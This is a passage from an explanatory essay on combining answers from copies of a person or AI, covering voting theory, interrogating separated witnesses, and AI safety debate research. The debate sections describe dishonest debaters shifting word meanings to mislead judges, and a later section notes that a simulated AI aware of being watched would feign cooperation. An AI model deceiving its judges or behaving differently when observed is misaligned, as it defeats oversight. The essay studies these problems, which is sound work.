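This holds much more generally. Andrew McLennan proved in 1998, in work on juries, that if interchangeable players share one payoff, no single player can do better by departing from the best policy they could all follow. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is true even if the shared policy is only at least as good as *nearby* policies that everyone could follow. No single player can then do better with any other choice, however different.

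The proof is by contradiction. Suppose A is the best policy for ten players to share, but one of them could raise the shared payoff by an amount *g* by switching to B alone. Now let every player switch to B independently with a tiny probability ε. The chance that exactly one player switches is about 10ε, and the payoff then rises by *g*. The chance that two or more switch is at most 45ε², so if ε is small enough, the expected gain from single switches outweighs any expected loss from multiple switches. "Nearly always A, occasionally B" would therefore be a better common policy than A, which contradicts the assumption that A was the best.

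The theorem doesn't require the players to have the same role. Emmons and colleagues consider agents who choose their plans before learning which role or starting point each will get. If all of them are equally likely to get each role, a common policy can specify different actions for different roles, such as correcting if you are the copy and not correcting if you are the original.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best common policy is very good. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups waiting for a ride, one to go home and the other to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If both must follow the same policy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing its policy alone, but together they could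 get 2 by going to different groups.

The theorem also doesn't work in reverse. In another version, both groups are so large that each needs both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. If both drivers toss fair coins, they match half the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. But this is the worst policy they could share, and they would always match if both drove home. So an agent that finds no reason to change its own answer can't conclude that it and its copy are using a good rule.

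### Who counts as running the same reasoning?

To choose a rule for both players, the copy has to know that the contestant will choose the same rule. This is easy to establish when the two are runs of one program with the same input. When the match is less exact, what an agent thinks it controls depends on where it draws the boundary around itself, as Demski and Garrabrant note.

Past agreement isn't enough to draw that boundary. Suppose the contestant has a sister whose father taught her to take a fifth off every clock reading, so she uses the same 0.8 multiplier as a copy giving its best answers. She never worked the rule out herself, so she keeps using it when the host starts to reward agreement as much as truth. If the copy thinks it is choosing for both of them, it will switch to 4/7 and lose 1.118 on average, whereas it would choose 0.72 and lose 1.008 if it knew she would stay at 0.8.

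The copy may not be able to settle this by examining its own reasoning, because what each player does depends partly on what it believes about the other. Armstrong bases his theory on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. If the copy and the contestant each believe that the other will use whatever rule they use themselves, both will choose 4/7 and the belief will be correct. But if each believes that the other chooses independently, both will choose 0.667, and neither will see any sign of a mistake.

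The gambler can find out more easily because he can change the incentives. He could ask the copy and the contestant about the same clocks under several weights on truth and agreement, and see whether their multipliers change together. The sister would fail this test even if her answers had matched the copy's in every earlier round.

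## How should each copy answer when many answers are combined?

The gambler can also run many copies and combine their replies. Each copy then has to consider how its reply affects the combined answer. Suppose the gambler copied the contestant because she knows about paintings and he wants the truth. Suppose also that every copy wants his final answer to be right, whether or not it matches hers.

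### Private clues and a majority vote

The host shows a painting from a collection that is 70 per cent genuine. Each copy sees a photograph of a different part of the painting and forms an impression, "genuine" or "forgery". The impression is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the painting is genuine or forged, and the copies' errors are independent. The copies can't talk to each other, and the gambler goes with the majority answer.

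Out of a hundred paintings, 28 genuine ones and 18 forgeries will look forged to a given copy, so a painting that looks forged is still 61 per cent likely to be genuine. The copy's best answer is therefore "genuine" whether its photograph looks genuine or forged. Every other copy reaches the same conclusion, so the vote is unanimous and the gambler is right 70 per cent of the time, which he could have managed without a scanner by always guessing "genuine".

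Now suppose each copy reports its impression instead. With three copies, the majority is right if all three impressions are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

That is worse than 70 per cent. The figure rises to 68.3 per cent with five copies, 71.0 with seven, and about 98 with 101. Together the impressions contain a lot of information, and all of it is lost when each copy gives its best answer.

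In general, let π be the base rate of the likelier answer, *q* the accuracy of one impression, and *n* the number of copies, which is odd. If π is smaller than *q*, a copy's best answer is the same as its impression, and it has nothing to decide. If π is larger, the copies do better by all reporting their impressions when

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > π,

where the sum runs over every *k* above *n*/2. The left side is the chance that most of the impressions are right. In this example it first exceeds 70 per cent with seven copies.

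The copies also have to do this together. If the others all say "genuine", a lone report of "forgery" changes nothing.

In political science, *informative voting* means voting for whatever one's clue indicates, and *sincere voting* means voting for the option one would choose if deciding alone (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Two-Round Voting*). A copy that gives its best answer is voting sincerely, even though its vote doesn't show what it saw.

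### When a single vote matters

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and a very large one is almost certain to. The theorem assumes that people vote for what they believe. Austen-Smith and Banks's *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) showed that voting this way can be irrational even when all the voters want the same thing.

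This is because a vote makes a difference only when the other votes are evenly split. A voter should therefore ask what would be true in that case.

Han and colleagues give an example in which voters want a strict COVID-19 policy only if the risk is high. A voter gets a "high" signal 90 per cent of the time when the risk is high and 60 per cent of the time when it is low. Suppose there are three voters and the two risk levels are equally likely beforehand. A voter with a high signal should think the risk is probably high, with odds of 3 to 2. But her vote matters only if the other two disagree, which means one of them got a low signal, and low signals are rare when the risk is high. Taking all three signals together, the odds are 16 to 9 that the risk is *low*, so she should vote against the policy.

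If all three vote for what they believe, they are right 66.2 per cent of the time. If one of them always votes against the policy, this rises to 72.5 per cent. According to Acharya and Meirowitz's *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (2014), the earlier finding was that sincere voting is stable in large groups only in "knife edge cases", where the signals are equally reliable in both states of the world.

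The photographs are equally reliable whether the painting is genuine or forged, but the base rate is uneven, which also causes problems when there are few copies. Suppose seven copies report their impressions. One copy's vote matters only when the other six are split three to three. Those six impressions then cancel out, leaving the base rate and the copy's own photograph, which together favor "genuine" even if the painting looks forged in the photograph. The copy should therefore always say "genuine", which raises the majority's accuracy from 71.0 to 73.8 per cent. With 101 copies, the same switch gains only about a tenth of a percentage point, because an even split is much rarer.

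If a second copy also always says "genuine", the figure rises slightly, to 74.0 per cent. With a third it falls to 72.1, and if all seven do it, the gambler is back to 70. It works best if two copies ignore their photographs and five report them, but the copies are nearly identical and can't talk, so they have no way to decide which two. Han and colleagues raise the same difficulty about identical voters who need somebody to cast the opposite vote.

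A copy that follows the argument about even splits should expect the other copies to follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a jury of nine in which everyone believes the defendant is guilty. Each juror assumes that the others will vote for what they believe, reasons that their own vote matters only if four colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, and so votes to acquit. Because all nine reason this way, their assumption about each other is false and they acquit unanimously.

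Copies that must all follow the same rule can do better by randomizing. If each copy whose photograph looks forged still says "genuine" one time in five, the majority of seven is right 72.9 per cent of the time, which is close to the best a shared rule can achieve. If all the copies follow the best shared rule, none can improve the result by changing only its own vote, as is true of other players who share one payoff.

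### Letting the gambler apply the base rate

The base rate should count once when the answers are combined. If every copy gives its best answer, the base rate decides every vote. The simplest solution is for the copies to report their impressions, which leave out the base rate, and for the gambler to apply it to the total.

The odds start at 7 to 3 in favor of "genuine". Each impression of forgery is 3-to-2 evidence the other way, and each impression of a genuine painting cancels one of these. A lead of two votes for "forgery" is 9-to-4 evidence, or 2.25, just short of the 2.33 needed to outweigh the starting odds. A lead of three is 27-to-8 evidence, which is enough. The gambler should call the painting a forgery only if "forgery" leads by at least three votes.

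| Number of copies | Best answers, simple majority | Impressions, simple majority | Impressions, gambler applies the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 70% | 68.3% | 74.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| 101 | 70% | about 98% | about 98% |

With this rule, the copies no longer have a reason to vote against their own clues. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) credits Austen-Smith and Banks with the general result. When voters are equally able, each can rationally report their own clue, given that the others do, if and only if the voting rule is the best one for combining such reports. With seven copies, a vote now matters only when the other six favor "forgery" by four to two. If the copy's own photograph looks forged, the lead grows to three and "forgery" is more likely. Otherwise, the lead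 shrinks to one and "genuine" is more likely.

The gambler can choose a voting rule without knowing how sophisticated his copies are. Costinot and Kartik (2009) show that, when voters share the same preferences, the best voting rule is the same whether they vote strategically, sincerely or informatively, or are a mixture of these types.

The copies had to choose between honesty and usefulness only because the gambler allowed them a single word. He can avoid the problem by asking for probabilities instead. A copy that saw a genuine-looking part of the painting will say the painting is 78 per cent likely to be genuine, and a copy that saw a forged-looking part will say it is 61 per cent likely to be genuine. Both answers are honest, and the gambler can tell from them what each copy saw. He can then count how many copies saw each kind of part and apply the base rate once.

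Han and colleagues propose holding a poll before the vote, another method that keeps the single-word answer. Voters report their clues in the poll, see the totals, and then vote for what they now believe. With seven copies, this gives the same 75.9 per cent as in the table, even if the gambler doesn't know the base rate, because the copies do. Han and colleagues also tested the method with AI agents as voters. When the signals were lopsided, agents that used a reasoning model reached the right decision more often with a poll than without one. Some of them changed their votes after seeing the poll results.

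### Averages and unequal copies

Averaging has a similar problem. In the clock question, a copy's best answer is its measurement reduced by a fifth, because the show's clocks are usually close to right. If the gambler averages ten such answers, the result is still a fifth too close to zero, even if the copies' noise cancels out. The average squared error is 0.224, compared with 0.1 if the copies report their raw measurements. Best answers are slightly better with two copies (0.48 against 0.50), but raw measurements are better with three or more.

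According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average of many independent estimates approaches the truth when each estimate is right on average, whatever the true value is. Raw measurements meet this condition, unlike cautious best answers.

When some copies are better than others, a worse copy may help most by giving the same answer every time, whatever the question. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of an expert who is always right and a colleague who is almost always right. When they disagree, the committee chooses the option that was likelier beforehand. Suppose the gambler has a perfect copy and a slightly damaged one, and chooses "genuine", the likelier answer, whenever they disagree. The damaged copy should always say "forgery", which leaves the decision to the perfect copy. If the perfect copy also says "forgery", they agree and the gambler is right. If it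 says "genuine", they disagree, so he chooses "genuine" and is right again. This requires the damaged copy to know that it is the damaged one, and a gambler who knows this can simply ignore it.

### When every copy inherits the same mistake

The photographs gave each copy a clue that the others didn't have. But copies of one person usually have the same memories and see the same question. Suppose the host asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the core answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Each copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly giving the opposite of the core answer.

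One copy is right if the core answer is right and it doesn't slip, or if the core answer is wrong and it does:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

With several copies, let *m* be the chance that most of them give the core answer. The majority is then right with probability

0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.2 + 0.6*m*.

For three copies, *m* is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896, so the majority is right 73.8 per cent of the time. With five copies the majority is right 76.5 per cent of the time, and with seven, 78.0 per cent. Voting removes the random slips but not the contestant's own mistakes, so even if *m* reached its maximum of 1, the majority would be right only 80 per cent of the time.

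*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a theorem of this kind about juries. The jurors all hear the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation. But that interpretation may be wrong if the evidence is misleading, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. For the copies, the core answer takes the place of the ideal interpretation, and it includes the contestant's misconceptions.

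A gambler who overlooks this will be far too confident. If he treats the copies as independent witnesses who are each right 68 per cent of the time, he will think the majority answer of 101 copies is almost certain to be right. But when one copy is wrong, another is wrong 50 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent overall, because the first error is a sign that the core answer may be wrong. Suppose the two answers are equally likely beforehand and three copies agree. He could be 91 per cent confident if the copies were independent, but he should be only 79 per cent confident, and a thousand more copies giving the same answer would add less than one percentage point. Dietrich and List point out that even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors might therefore not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

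Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the core answer is wrong. A single copy gets 20 per cent of these right by slipping, but a majority of three gets only 10.4 per cent. The gain on the other questions outweighs this loss because there are four times as many of them.

Even so, each copy should give its best answer. It has no private information to add, and it can't tell whether it has made a mistake. If the other copies are evenly split, its own answer is the best guide left. If they aren't, its vote doesn't change the result.

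The gambler can raise the limit by copying more people. Suppose he finds three contestants who are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. He runs many copies of each, takes the majority answer for each person, and then the majority of those three answers. He will be right nearly 89.6 per cent of the time. In practice the gain will probably be smaller, because different people also share causes of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among these causes shared evidence, concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise or heat.

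If the gambler goes back to predicting the contestant, he wants the copies to repeat her mistakes. If she never slips, one copy matches her 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three 89.6 per cent and a majority of five 94.2 per cent, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as more copies are added. If she slips as often as the copies do, the limit is again 80 per cent, because no number of copies can predict her slips.

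Many copies can even make up for a very poor scanner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by List and Goodin for votes among more than two options, where the most common answer wins. The right answer doesn't need majority support, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. Suppose each copy gives the core answer on Australia's capital only 35 per cent of the time, with the rest split evenly among the other three cities. A single copy is a poor guide to what the contestant believes, but with enough copies her core answer will almost certainly be the most common reply.

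### When one success is enough

Sometimes only one of the copies has to be right. Suppose the contestant has hidden a ring, and her two copies have forgotten where. Both think there is a 60 per cent chance it is in the desk and a 40 per cent chance it is in the wardrobe. The gambler asks each copy for one place and searches every place they name.

The best answer of each copy is the desk. If both give it, he finds the ring 60 per cent of the time, and one of the copies was useless. If instead each says "desk" with probability *x*, independently of the other, he finds the ring with probability

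0.6[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + 0.4(1 − *x*²) = 0.4 + 1.2*x* − *x*².

The first term is the chance that the ring is in the desk and at least one copy says so, and the second is the same for the wardrobe. The total is highest when *x* is 0.6, and he then finds the ring 76 per cent of the time.

Here the two copies should choose at random, although that was a mistake when one copy had to match one answer. If one copy votes for the desk, a second vote for the desk adds nothing, while a vote for the wardrobe covers the other 40 per cent. The copies therefore need to give different answers, and as long as they follow the same rule and can't talk to each other, they can only do that by chance.

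Accidental slips can provide most of the gain from deliberate randomizing. If both copies try to say "desk" but each slips and says "wardrobe" 20 per cent of the time, *x* is 0.8 and the gambler finds the ring 72 per cent of the time. Copies that know about their slips should randomize less. To say "desk" 60 per cent of the time, they should aim for it two-thirds of the time. The gain depends on the slips being independent. If a fault in the scanner makes both copies slip together, they always name the same place, and the gambler finds the ring only 56 per cent of the time.

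Even 76 per cent is a poor result, because the gambler can search both places and find the ring every time. He could number the copies and tell the first to name the most likely place and the second to name the next most likely. The copies can do this only if something tells them apart, as with the two taxis that needed to serve different groups. He could also ask a single copy for its two best guesses. This is usually better when he can act on several answers, since a copy that ranks its options honestly doesn't have to guess what another copy will do.

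### Answers that have to fit together

Copies that each answer single questions as well as possible can still give a bad combined answer. Suppose the contestant has one concert ticket, for either Friday or Saturday. The scanner loses her memory of which day it is and fills the gap at random in each copy, so each copy clearly remembers one day or the other. The gambler asks one copy how many tickets she has for Friday, asks another how many she has for Saturday, and adds up the replies.

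Each copy says 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nothing that survived the scan favors either day, so no copy could do better on its own question. But although everyone involved knows that she has exactly one ticket, the two answers add up to 1 only half the time. They add up to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 a quarter of the time. With ten such pairs of questions, the chance that every total is right is less than one in a thousand.

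The copies give each answer with the right probability, but they have lost the connection between the two answers. Testing them on one question at a time can't reveal this. The gambler would have to ask the contestant both questions and compare her pair of answers with the copies' answers. To combine hundreds of answers, he would have to check the connections among all of them, which would be impractical.

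If he has only two questions, he can ask the same copy both. It remembers only one day, so its answers will always add up to 1, even if it remembers the wrong day. This doesn't work when a task is too large for any one copy. AI safety researchers have considered systems that would answer hard questions by consulting a model of one person many times. The output of such a system may poorly predict what the same number of perfect copies would produce.

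It may still be useful in its own right. The replies come from a group of people who are all nearly the contestant but differ in small ways, such as which night they think the concert is. People this similar should be able to divide up a long calculation and check each other's steps, and their disagreement about the concert will rarely matter. The less the scanner loses, the smaller these differences are. A mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it, but the gambler can reduce this risk by asking several copies each question and taking the majority answer.

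Majority votes can also restore some of the lost connections. If 55 per cent of the copies remember Friday, a large enough vote will give one ticket for Friday and none for Saturday, which is the right total. But suppose there are three possible nights, and 40 per cent of the copies remember Friday, 30 per cent Saturday and 30 per cent Sunday. For each night, most copies will say she has no ticket, so the three votes imply that she has none. The gambler should instead ask every copy which night the ticket is for, take the most common reply, and work out the three numbers from that.

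## What if the copy's answer is used to test or exploit the original?

A predictor who questions several copies separately can compare their replies as well as combine them. If the replies conflict, the original may be lying or may have no settled view. The predictor may also want to use the replies against the original, for example to beat her in a bet. In both cases, the copy has reason to consider how its reply will affect her.

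### Cross-examining a debater

Barnes and colleagues used the idea of questioning copies to test for honesty in their research on debate at OpenAI in 2019. Two experts argue about a physics puzzle before a judge who knows less, with one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted rules under which the honest expert nearly always wins, because similar rules could be used to train AI systems that know more than their judges. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

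In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and distract from the weak part of the argument. The researchers therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim at a time. This exposed a problem with vague words. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

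Both smaller claims are true if "between" includes both endpoints, but then he has counted 5 twice. If the second range starts just above 5, he has counted nothing twice, but the second claim is false. He can switch between these meanings depending on which part is challenged, and a judge who looks at one part at a time may not notice.

With primes, his opponent could ask what "between" means. The physics debates were harder. In one argument about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air and sometimes meant only the ice. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the difference, but the explanation didn't reliably work.

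The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*. A debater questions a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent wrote the claim, and can quote its answers. In their primes example, the copy replies that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater can then attack the second claim, because the only prime in that range is 7.

The copy doesn't know which claim came under attack later, so it doesn't know which meaning will be convenient. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained the rule by defining a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant just after writing it. The copy must either settle on one meaning or answer at random. If it picks at random between two meanings, ten fresh copies will all agree only 1 time in 512.

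Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can foresee every question in a hostile debate. A copy makes the list unnecessary, because the opponent can ask the copy for any claim that would have been on it.

### Why the truth helps separated copies agree

Police use the same principle when they interview suspects in separate rooms. Suppose the host thinks the contestant met somebody the night before the show who gave her the questions. He asks two copies of her separately where she ate that night, who was with her, how she got home and when. Each question has three plausible answers.

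If the copies are honest and each remembers correctly 90 per cent of the time, both are right about a given question 81 per cent of the time and about all four questions 43 per cent of the time (0.81⁴). If they lie and each picks one of the three answers at random, they match on a given question a third of the time and on all four about 1 per cent of the time (1/81).

The honest copies don't need to predict each other. The truth is something like a focal point for them, but they find it by remembering the evening rather than by looking for what stands out. Honest copies are about 35 times as likely as these liars to match fully.

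But a host who treats any mismatch as proof of lying will accuse 57 per cent of the honest pairs. He needs to ask more questions and allow for some mistakes. The table leaves out the small chance that two honest copies make the same mistake. Its last column is for liars who share a favorite story, with each liar telling it 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two stories 10 per cent of the time.

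| Test | Honest copies pass | Liars who pick at random pass | Liars with the same favorite story pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on all 4 questions | 43% | 1.2% | 19% |
| Match on at least 3 of 4 | 83% | 11% | 58% |
| Match on at least 12 of 20 | 99% | 1.3% | 79% |

The last column is the worrying one for a test that uses copies, because two copies of one person are likely to find the same lie plausible, whereas two strangers may improvise different lies. In the extreme case, copies of a computer program that start from the same state and use the same random numbers will tell exactly the same lie. The host can still separate honest copies from liars who have a favorite story, but he needs about 200 questions and a pass mark near 148 for error rates of about 1 per cent.

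Random slips by honest copies are also a problem for the debate rule. A debater may put the same question to the opponent's copies about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater's copies slip 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten gives a different answer is 40 per cent. A dishonest opponent could present that slip as a contradiction. The judge would be much less likely to be misled if shown all ten answers.

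### Liars who prepare

Liars can agree on a story before the questioning starts. The standard model in computer science allows for this, and *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) compares it to a detective with isolated suspects, who may share a strategy beforehand but can't talk once the interrogation begins. If the contestant decided before the scan to say that she ate alone at home, every copy will remember that decision, so their agreement shows only that they have a common story.

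A prepared story is less useful when every false story contradicts itself. Suppose two copies claim to know how to color a map with three colors so that neighboring countries always differ, but no such coloring exists. The examiner picks one of the map's 100 borders at random and asks the first copy for the colors of the two countries that meet there. He then picks one of those two countries at random and asks the second copy for that country's color. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) describes a test of this form, in which the second question checks that both witnesses are answering from one fixed set of values.

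Whatever colors the second copy has in mind, at least one border must have the same color on both sides. If the examiner picks that border, the first copy has to name two different colors, so it contradicts the second copy about at least one of the two countries. The examiner has an even chance of asking about that country. Each round therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the liars, and a thousand rounds with fresh copies catch them more than 99 per cent of the time. The test works only if the second copy doesn't know which border the examiner asked the first about.

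This test tolerates far less noise than the interview. Honest copies that each misremember one color in a hundred would fail more than one round in 200, so they could look worse than careful liars.

Computer scientists have used separated witnesses in practice. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) applies them to proofs that a logical formula has no solution. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the checker ran several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, while the programs producing the proofs did roughly 150 times as much work as a standard solver. But the protocol assumes that the witnesses are independent and have no memory of earlier questions, and the checker can't verify either assumption.

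### Partners who stand in for copies

Nobody can copy a human debater at an earlier moment, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a version for teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the later debate, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then sees everything up to the disputed claim, including the notes, and answers the question in his place. Alice's partner sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If she guesses correctly, Alice's team wins.

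If Bob has been honest, the two answers should look alike and the guess should be no better than chance. The researchers hadn't tested this version. A reader pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge could gain by making a spurious challenge, since a blind guess wins half the time. The reader suggested that such a challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

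A clever partner could also defeat the test by matching Bob's answer even when Bob is dishonest. Suppose the partner sees the two claims about primes and expects Alice to attack the second. He can predict that Bob will want "between" to include 5, and give that meaning himself. This is a second-order answer, and the better the partner is at predicting Bob, the weaker a match is as evidence of Bob's honesty. A coin flip after the partner has answered could decide which claim Alice attacks. If the two attacks call for different meanings, the partner can predict Bob's later answer only half the time.

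Second-order answers can also help honest copies. Suppose the host asks whether the contestant was at home "on Friday night", and both copies remember that she got home at eleven. Each has a 60 per cent chance of taking "night" to mean the evening, which makes the answer "no", and a 40 per cent chance of taking it in a way that makes the answer "yes". If they answer independently, they agree only 52 per cent of the time. A copy that wants to show it is honest should use the reading that the other is more likely to use. If it can give more than a yes or no, it should say "from eleven", which is true on either reading.

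### The disputes that cross-examination could settle

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. NEXP also includes problems whose solutions can grow exponentially, for example by doubling whenever the problem gets one item longer. These solutions may be far too long for anyone to read, like a coloring of a map with more countries than a judge could list.

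An examiner gains in the same way by adding witnesses. According to *Non-Locality and Zero-Knowledge MIPs* (2019), an examiner with limited time can settle the problems in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful witness, and those in NEXP by questioning several who can't communicate with each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) traces the intuition to suspects covering up a crime, who find it hard to keep their lies consistent.

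In a debate, the gain comes from pinning down details that the judge can't read. Suppose the dishonest debater gives a false result for a calculation with a million steps. The honest debater can ask for the intermediate result at the halfway point, decide which half contains an error, and repeat the process on that half. After about twenty halvings, a single wrong step remains, which the judge can check. But if each intermediate result is too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and change the details later.

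With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask for one digit at a time from a copy that has seen none of the later debate. If the copies usually give the same digits, those digits form a fixed account, and the honest debater can find the step where it goes wrong. If the opponent later changes a digit, asking a few more copies will probably expose the contradiction.

The proof also uses a copy as a predictor. It assumes that the two debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater can predict how the dishonest one's copies will answer. This lets the honest debater find the error without asking about every digit.

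### Where debate research stands

The claim about NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says it remains unclear whether debate works for debaters with realistic limits. It also notes that debate has helped both human and AI judges in experiments, with exceptions when there were fewer rounds or the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge.

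The main obstacle is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a mistake that neither debater can find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes cross-examination, which it describes as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a claim is true. But it still lists obfuscated arguments as an open problem. If the honest debater has to guess which half of an argument contains the only mistake, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the mistake after ten halvings. Questioning copies doesn't help, because they don't know where the mistake is either.

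*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the debate so that one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The second system doesn't have to name the false claim. If one of ten claims is false and it can't tell which, it can give each a 90 per cent probability.

This requires a stability condition, meaning that small changes in the probabilities mustn't change the final answer much. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol returns no answer when the condition fails, so it stays safe but is of little use if that happens often. They didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case for an AI system's safety on this basis. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the condition further, but focuses more on what debaters can compute than on whether they give a consistent account.

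Barnes and colleagues also had a worry closer to the problem of the imperfect copy. A debater wants its own copies to agree with one another, but doesn't want its opponent, which is also a copy, to predict them. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates can't agree on a move in secret, and they lose if they choose different ones. Opponents will foresee and beat a predictable choice, but teammates who choose at random pick different moves two-thirds of the time. The researchers think the debate game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

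### When the predictor bets against the original

In matching pennies, the gambler and the contestant each show one side of a coin. The gambler wins £1 from the contestant if the sides match and pays her £1 if they don't. Before they play, he asks her copy which side she will show. Suppose the copy cares about the contestant's money rather than the accuracy of its reply.

If the gambler believes whatever the copy says, it should name the side the original is less likely to show. But if he knows the copy always does this, he can bet on the other side. Let *a* be the chance that the copy names the side she will show. A gambler who knows *a* will follow the reply when *a* is above one half and reverse it when *a* is below. He wins with probability *a* or 1 − *a*, whichever is larger. This is lowest when *a* is one half, so the copy protects her best by tossing a coin to choose its answer or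 by saying nothing.

A lie reveals less when there are more options, but it still reveals something. If the original has hidden a ring in one of four boxes, a copy that always names an empty box raises the gambler's chance of finding it from 25 to 33 per cent. The copy should name each box with equal probability, wherever the ring is.

Even if the copy's answer reveals nothing, the gambler can still use what he already knows about the contestant. If she shows heads 70 per cent of the time and he has noticed, he can win 70 per cent of the games by always showing heads. She also has to choose at random, in a way the copy can't reproduce. This is even more important if the copy can't tell that it is the copy, because it then follows the same policy as she does.

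*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. An opponent gains nothing from learning only that the robot plays each move with a one-third chance, but wins every game if they can also predict its random number generator.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator or helps the player being simulated. Suppose the contestant picks a number from 1 to 10, and the gambler wins £1 from her if he guesses it and pays her £1 if he doesn't. He loses an average of 80p per game without a copy of her, but with a perfect copy he wins £1 every time, minus the cost of running it.

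### When the original wants to be predictable

Being simulated can help an original that needs somebody's trust. In the main example of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the whole $50,000 profit. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money and neither gains anything.

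Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. The company would like to cooperate just often enough that she sometimes trusts it without checking. In the resulting equilibrium, it defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice runs the simulation five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise. Each is then indifferent between their options:

- Blind trust earns Alice 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulating earns her 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is the same.
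- Cooperating earns the company 25, and defecting earns it 150 × 1/6, which is also 25.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, so both are better off than when she walks away.

Alice's simulation is informative only if the simulated AI does not know it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge. Otherwise, the AI would always appear to cooperate, and Alice would learn nothing and walk away. An uninformative copy protects its original in matching pennies, but in this game it leaves both sides without a profit.

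The game also assumes a perfect copy. Suppose instead that, one time in twenty, the copy does the opposite of what the original would do. By the same calculation, the company then defects 8.6 per cent of the time, Alice simulates 88 per cent of the time, and she still gains about $14,300. But if the copy is wrong more than one time in seven, Alice will trust a defecting AI so often that the company does better by defecting even if she always simulates, and cooperation breaks down completely.

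It also fails if simulation reveals only how likely the robot is to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues use a similar game in which cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection moves $100,000 from Alice to the robot's owner, and a simulation costs $2,000. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust the robot even if it cooperates only slightly more than 83 per cent of the time, so the owner has no reason to offer a better one. But at that rate, her average gain from trusting the robot is too small to cover the $2,000. She therefore stops simulating, and then has no reason to trust the robot.

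They find a solution if Alice can secretly choose a safer arrangement, with half the profit and a quarter of the possible loss. She will then trust the robot fully only if it cooperates at least about 88 per cent of the time. The owner prefers that she trust it fully, so he has a reason to offer that rate, and Alice can make enough to pay for the simulation.

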